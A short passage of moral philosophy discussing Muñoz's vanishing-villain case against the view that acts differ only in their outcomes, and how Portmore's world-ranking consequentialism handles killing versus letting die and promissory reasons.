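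Someone might say that killing one to save five is worse than letting one die to save five. To make the effects of the two acts the same, Muñoz imagines a villain who can make people vanish by willing it. In one case, five people are about to vanish, and he saves them by making a sixth vanish. In the other, all six are about to vanish, and he can save either the five or the one, so he saves the five. In both cases five people live and one vanishes, and no bodily movement distinguishes the acts. If acts differ only in what they produce, these two do not differ. Anyone who thinks the killing is worse must therefore think there is more to an act than producing an outcome, and so gives up the best reason for thinking that only outcomes matter.

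The obvious reply is that the outcomes differ in the broad sense of "outcome", in which one act produces a killing and the other doesn't. Muñoz answers that these broad outcomes differ only because the acts already do. It also wouldn't help the consequentialist to say that the killing is worse because it is wrong or because it violates a right, since she was supposed to explain wrongness by the badness of the outcome, so she has to say that killing is bad in itself.

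Portmore can avoid this problem because his view doesn't depend on any claim about the aims of action. He can accept that killing and letting die are different kinds of act and still rank the worlds that contain them. But he then needs another argument against the possibility that Dana's promise directly gives her a reason to drive Luis, without first giving her a reason to prefer a world in which she does.
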